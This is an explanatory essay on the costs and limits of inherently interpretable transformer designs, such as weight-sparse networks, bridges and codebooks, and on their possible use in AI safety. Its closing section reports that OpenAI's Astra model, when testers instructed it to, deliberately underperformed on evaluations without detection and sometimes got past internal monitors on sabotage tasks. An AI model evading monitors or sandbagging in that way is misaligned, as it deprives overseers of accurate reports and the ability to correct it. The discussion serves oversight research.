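One reply is to match the network's internal activations as well as its outputs. This rules out surrogates that reach the same answers by an unrelated route, but a surrogate can still diverge from the original. Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks did so even though they differed from the original only in one layer's attention. Matching a layer's output also doesn't guarantee recovering its parts. The transcoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained on their Sparse Transformer reproduced a layer's output with a normalized error of only 0.01, but its features matched the layer's neurons only roughly.

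Another check is to test the surrogate on data unlike the sample. Yan and colleagues' method penalizes an error in any direction in proportion to the input's variance in that direction. If activations have a typical size of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the penalty for the same error is 10,000 times smaller in the second. The method can therefore leave a large error there, which becomes serious if new text produces large activations in that direction.

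Yan and colleagues also tried a version that uses no text and treats all directions equally. At a quarter of the original number of nonzero weights, this version's error in the weights was 37% of their size, compared with 41% for the version fitted to text, but the fitted version had the lower loss on ordinary text. They acknowledge that matching the average loss can't guarantee agreement on every input.

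A third reply is to apply interventions from the surrogate to the original network, as in the steering tests. This checks whether a part that seems to matter in the surrogate has a counterpart that the original uses.

Before an explanation of the surrogate counts as an explanation of the original, it would be reasonable to require that:

1. The two models make the same predictions on individual inputs, including the same mistakes.
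2. They still agree on unfamiliar inputs, including ones that someone has designed to break the explanation.
3. Researchers can translate activations in both directions wherever the explanation refers to them, and either model can continue from the translation.
4. Interventions have effects of similar size in both models, and parts that the explanation calls irrelevant are irrelevant in the original too.
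5. Surrogates fitted from other random starts or other samples lead to the same explanation.

No method described here has met all these requirements. Bridges come closest, because their training makes activations translatable between models, and Gao and colleagues have used them to transfer two interventions. Sparse factors stay close to the original weights before fine-tuning, but Yan and colleagues note that the units may depend on the sample, the starting point and the chosen sparsity.

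A narrower claim needs less evidence. For example, to show that a dense network uses a certain direction to represent the type of quote, it may be enough to change that direction in many contexts and compare the effects with those of random changes.

Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged sparse network only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. A sparse network trained on deception would then be most reliable on the examples that researchers had collected, but a developer would most want to know about the examples that the researchers had missed.

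## Performance cost, scaling and use for frontier models

Gao and colleagues want to limit bridged networks to narrow behaviours because sparse networks need so much computation. Other designs cost almost nothing, but the published figures are hard to compare because they measure different things:

- **Higher loss at the same size.** The new network has as many parameters as the ordinary one but predicts text less well.
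- **More training compute for the same loss.** The developer makes up for the difference with a bigger network or a longer training run.
- **Slower inference.** The finished model needs more computation for every token.
- **Engineering effort.** Someone has to write new software and find new training settings, while ordinary transformers benefit from years of tuning.

Codebook models need only fine-tuning, but they generate text at most half as fast as ordinary models. This slowdown matters more when people use the model heavily. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two, so inference has used as much compute as training once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as the training run did. For a popular model, slow inference can therefore be a bigger drawback than slow training.

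### Why hardware favours dense matrices

Transformers spend most of their computation on matrix multiplication, and the chips that run them have special circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues cite figures that put these circuits, called Tensor Cores, at about 989 trillion operations per second on Nvidia's H100 chip, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Tensor Cores are fast partly because the chip loads a whole block of neighbouring numbers at once and uses each number many times.

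Now suppose only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A block of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries, of which about 33 are nonzero. If their positions are random, the chance that a block contains only zeros is less than one in 100 trillion. The chip therefore can't skip any blocks, and 99.9% of its multiplications involve a zero.

The alternative is to fetch the nonzero weights one at a time and multiply them on the slower part of the chip. Since that part is about 16 times slower, this should save time when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it saved time only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time. With one nonzero weight in 1,000, the best possible speedup is about 60-fold.

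A chip designed for sparse networks would need wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and this wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for more arithmetic units. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse networks can never run as efficiently as dense ones. Nvidia's chips support one regular pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

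Mixture-of-experts layers mostly avoid the problem because each expert is a dense block. The chip skips the inactive experts and runs the others on its Tensor Cores, although routing tokens to experts adds some work. Single-neuron experts probably lose part of this advantage because the chip has to fetch each neuron separately.

TopK layers waste less computation than sparse weights but more than mixture-of-experts layers. They compute all their activations with an efficient dense multiplication, then discard most of the results. Skipping the inactive neurons in the second multiplication saves at most half of the layer's arithmetic. Finding the largest activations also takes time. Gao and colleagues did this much faster than the standard sorting method by guessing a threshold, counting the values above it and adjusting the guess.

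### What each design costs

The table gives the cost at equal performance where researchers measured it, and otherwise the cost they reported.

| Design | Tested by | Largest network | Cost | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Elhage and colleagues | About 50 billion parameters | Performs like an ordinary network between 5% smaller and 5% larger | Interpretable neurons rose from 35% to 60%, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest network |
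| Gated attention | Qiu and colleagues | 15 billion parameters | Less than 2% slower, with better predictions | Attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% |
| Sparse attention, added after training | *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* | 7 billion parameters | Extra training, no increase in loss | Circuits with up to 100 times fewer connections |
| Single-neuron experts | Schug | 4 billion parameters | None, if one counts arithmetic operations | Similar words use similar circuits; no ordinary network for comparison |
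| No LayerNorm | Baroni and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | Loss 0.01 to 0.07 higher | Exact direct effects of attention heads |
| Bilinear layers | Pearce and colleagues | 1.1 billion parameters | Loss about 0.05 higher after conversion | An exact formula for each layer |
| Codebooks on attention heads | Tamkin and colleagues | 410 million parameters | Predicts like a model less than half its size, at half the speed or less | Codes detect simple text patterns better than neurons do |
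| Selective gradient masking | Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | 5–6% more training compute | Relearning biology takes 350 steps, compared with 50 for RMU |
| TopK MLP layers | Korznikov and colleagues | About 42 million MLP weights (21 million in the network scored) | Eight times as many neurons per layer | Auto-interpretation score rose from 0.605 to 0.866 |
| Sparse weights | Gao and colleagues | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times as much compute | Circuits about 16 times smaller |

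The table can't show which design offers the largest gain relative to its overhead, because the gains have no common unit. Most of the low-overhead designs make one step of the analysis easier, while sparse weights are meant to simplify the whole computation.

Sparse attention looks like the main exception, because it kept the original loss with only about 0.4% of the attention connections and led to much smaller circuits. But those circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers, and someone would still have to work out what each of these computes, whereas the circuits in weight-sparse networks go down to single neurons.

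### The compute for a weight-sparse GPT-3

Gao and colleagues hope to build weight-sparse models that are as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The table compares this with estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models:

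| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Weight-sparse GPT-3 | 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Weight-sparse Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁹ |

Grok 4's training run is the largest that Epoch AI knows of, though companies rarely publish how much compute they use and larger runs may exist. Training a weight-sparse GPT-3 would take between 6% and about 60% of the compute used for Grok 4. A few companies could afford to do this, but the resulting model would only be as capable as GPT-3, which was released in 2020.

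At the same multiplier, one H100 running at its peak speed would take between 10 and 100 hours to process a million tokens with such a model. That is fast enough for research but far too slow for a commercial product.

Training a weight-sparse equivalent of Grok 4 would take more compute than the largest current training runs use. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would be big enough in three to four years, but by then developers could use the same compute to train a far more capable dense model.

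### Whether the multiplier can fall

Faster software for sparse matrices would speed up running these models more than training them. Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications of about equal size. One computes the layer's output, one passes the gradient back to its input, and one computes the gradient for its weights. Only the first two use the sparse weight matrix. The third is dense, so training would be at most three times faster even if the first two took no time.

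Most of the third multiplication is wasted, because the algorithm sets nearly all of the weights back to zero after each update. But it has to compute the updates to determine which weights to keep. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating this choice or spreading it over many steps. Adam causes a similar problem because it stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros. Discarding most of these averages made training noticeably worse.

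Better training methods might save more compute. Many neurons in the sparse networks end up dead, and Gao and colleagues think their algorithm is inefficient at finding good arrangements of connections. Removing weights gradually, as they did, would take a great deal of compute at large scale, but removing them within the first few steps led to a similar final loss. Combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts could also help, since the network would use only some of its weights on each token.

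Part of the cost may be unavoidable. If superposition lets a dense network do the work of a larger one, a network with less superposition has to be larger to match it. The estimate that sparse networks are 100–1,000 times as expensive as dense ones comes from small networks, and nobody knows whether the multiplier grows or shrinks with scale. A tenfold improvement seems possible. A weight-sparse GPT-3 would then be at most about 50% more expensive to train than GPT-4 was, but sparse networks would still be 10 to 100 times as expensive as dense ones.

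### Training frontier models to be interpretable

The most direct way to use these designs is to build frontier models with them, but developers would have to accept using more compute while they compete with each other. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, needing 5% more compute is equivalent to a delay of 11 days, needing twice as much to about five months, and needing 100–1,000 times as much to three or four years. When they announced their method, Gao and colleagues wrote that it will probably never be possible to use it to pretrain frontier models directly.

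Competition is a much weaker objection to designs that reduce performance by a few percent. Their main problem is that nobody has shown they make models much more interpretable at frontier scale. SoLU's advantage had mostly disappeared at 64 layers. The largest training run in Schug's comparison used 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 80 million times fewer than Grok 4's. A developer would have to risk an expensive training run on a benefit that might not appear.

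### Studying small models to understand large ones

Gao and colleagues mainly hope to fully interpret one model of moderate size. They think transformers may learn the same basic circuits whether they are sparse or dense, small or large. If so, researchers could use a catalogue of circuits from a GPT-3-level model to work out what to look for in a frontier model.

There is a good precedent for using small models to understand larger ones. Researchers studying tiny transformers worked out how a pair of attention heads continues repeated patterns, and later found heads with the same behaviour in much larger models.

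The evidence for other circuits is weak. Sparse and dense networks have high loss on mostly the same tokens, and both make errors on very long lists, but networks with different mechanisms could share these behaviours. Sheng and Fu compared the circuits directly, and the apparent overlap between the most important heads in a sparse and a dense network nearly vanished when they broke ties at random.

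A small model may also lack the mechanisms that matter most for safety. If only very capable models can carry out a deception over many steps, a model like GPT-3 will have no circuit for it. A good test would be to use a small model to predict a mechanism in a large one, then check the prediction by intervening on the large model.

### Explaining one narrow domain

Researchers could instead train a sparse network only on deception, refusal or goal-seeking, and use bridges to connect it to the frontier model. Gao and colleagues think that, even if most of the model remained unexplained, this could contribute to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

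This requires the computation for the domain to be separable from everything else the model does. That is plausible for closing a string, which takes nine connections, but much less plausible for deception. To mislead a customer about a refund, a model has to represent the refund policy, track what the customer believes and write something that sounds honest. Misleading a chemist requires different information. A sparse network that reproduced all of this might need to be almost as large as one trained on everything.

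Refusal may be easier to separate. Recognising a harmful request can take a lot of knowledge, but the decision to decline could still be simple.

Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder whose features are the coordinates of the sparse network's residual stream. The bridges may therefore add the known problems of sparse autoencoders, such as leaving out part of the information in the dense network.

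### Testing other tools

Researchers can also use interpretable networks to test tools intended for ordinary models. Of the four options, this needs the fewest resources, and it doesn't require a frontier developer's help. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of their networks for this purpose, with copies saved after every 10% of training. It is unclear whether results from such networks apply to ordinary ones.

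A method's failures on simple networks probably transfer to messier ones better than its successes do. If a sparse autoencoder can't recover the neurons of a network that has exactly the sparsity the autoencoder assumes, there is little reason to trust it on a network that doesn't.

The success of transcoders is harder to generalize. They recovered the neurons better than sparse autoencoders did, even when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features and tried two other variants of both methods. But a transcoder has almost the same form as an MLP layer in the Sparse Transformer, with a TopK step between two matrices, so it can copy the layer almost perfectly. A transcoder usually can't copy an ordinary MLP layer this closely, so the ranking could be different there.

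Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, for example, could reliably explain a far larger share of the nonzero weights in sparse networks than in dense ones.

### What OpenAI relied on in 2026

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company relies primarily on alignment, or training the model to behave as intended. As additional protection, it monitors Astra whenever outside users run it with tools. Inside the company, monitoring also covers the model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering.

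Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack quotes Astra's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

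OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that relying fully on the chain of thought is brittle, and that mechanistic interpretability could be more complete but is less immediately useful. The Astra overview calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, but it doesn't list reverse engineering among the model's safeguards. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

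There seems to be no public report of a frontier developer choosing an architecture because it is easier to interpret. Guide Labs, which is not a frontier developer, chose the architecture of its concept-based language model for this reason.

Astra's architecture may make its reasoning harder to follow. Fortune (2026) covered reports that the model uses recurrent depth, running the same layers several times before producing a token, which allows more reasoning between written tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring could become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". It is therefore unclear whether recurrent depth contributed to the decline in Astra's monitorability.

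The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* warns that even if OpenAI keeps the number of loops low for now, competition could push OpenAI or another developer to raise it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes tracking a model's opaque serial depth, which is roughly how much step-by-step reasoning it can do without writing anything legible. Developers can determine this depth before training from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned settings. More loops would increase the depth, so a developer that kept publishing it would also reveal when it had increased the number of loops.
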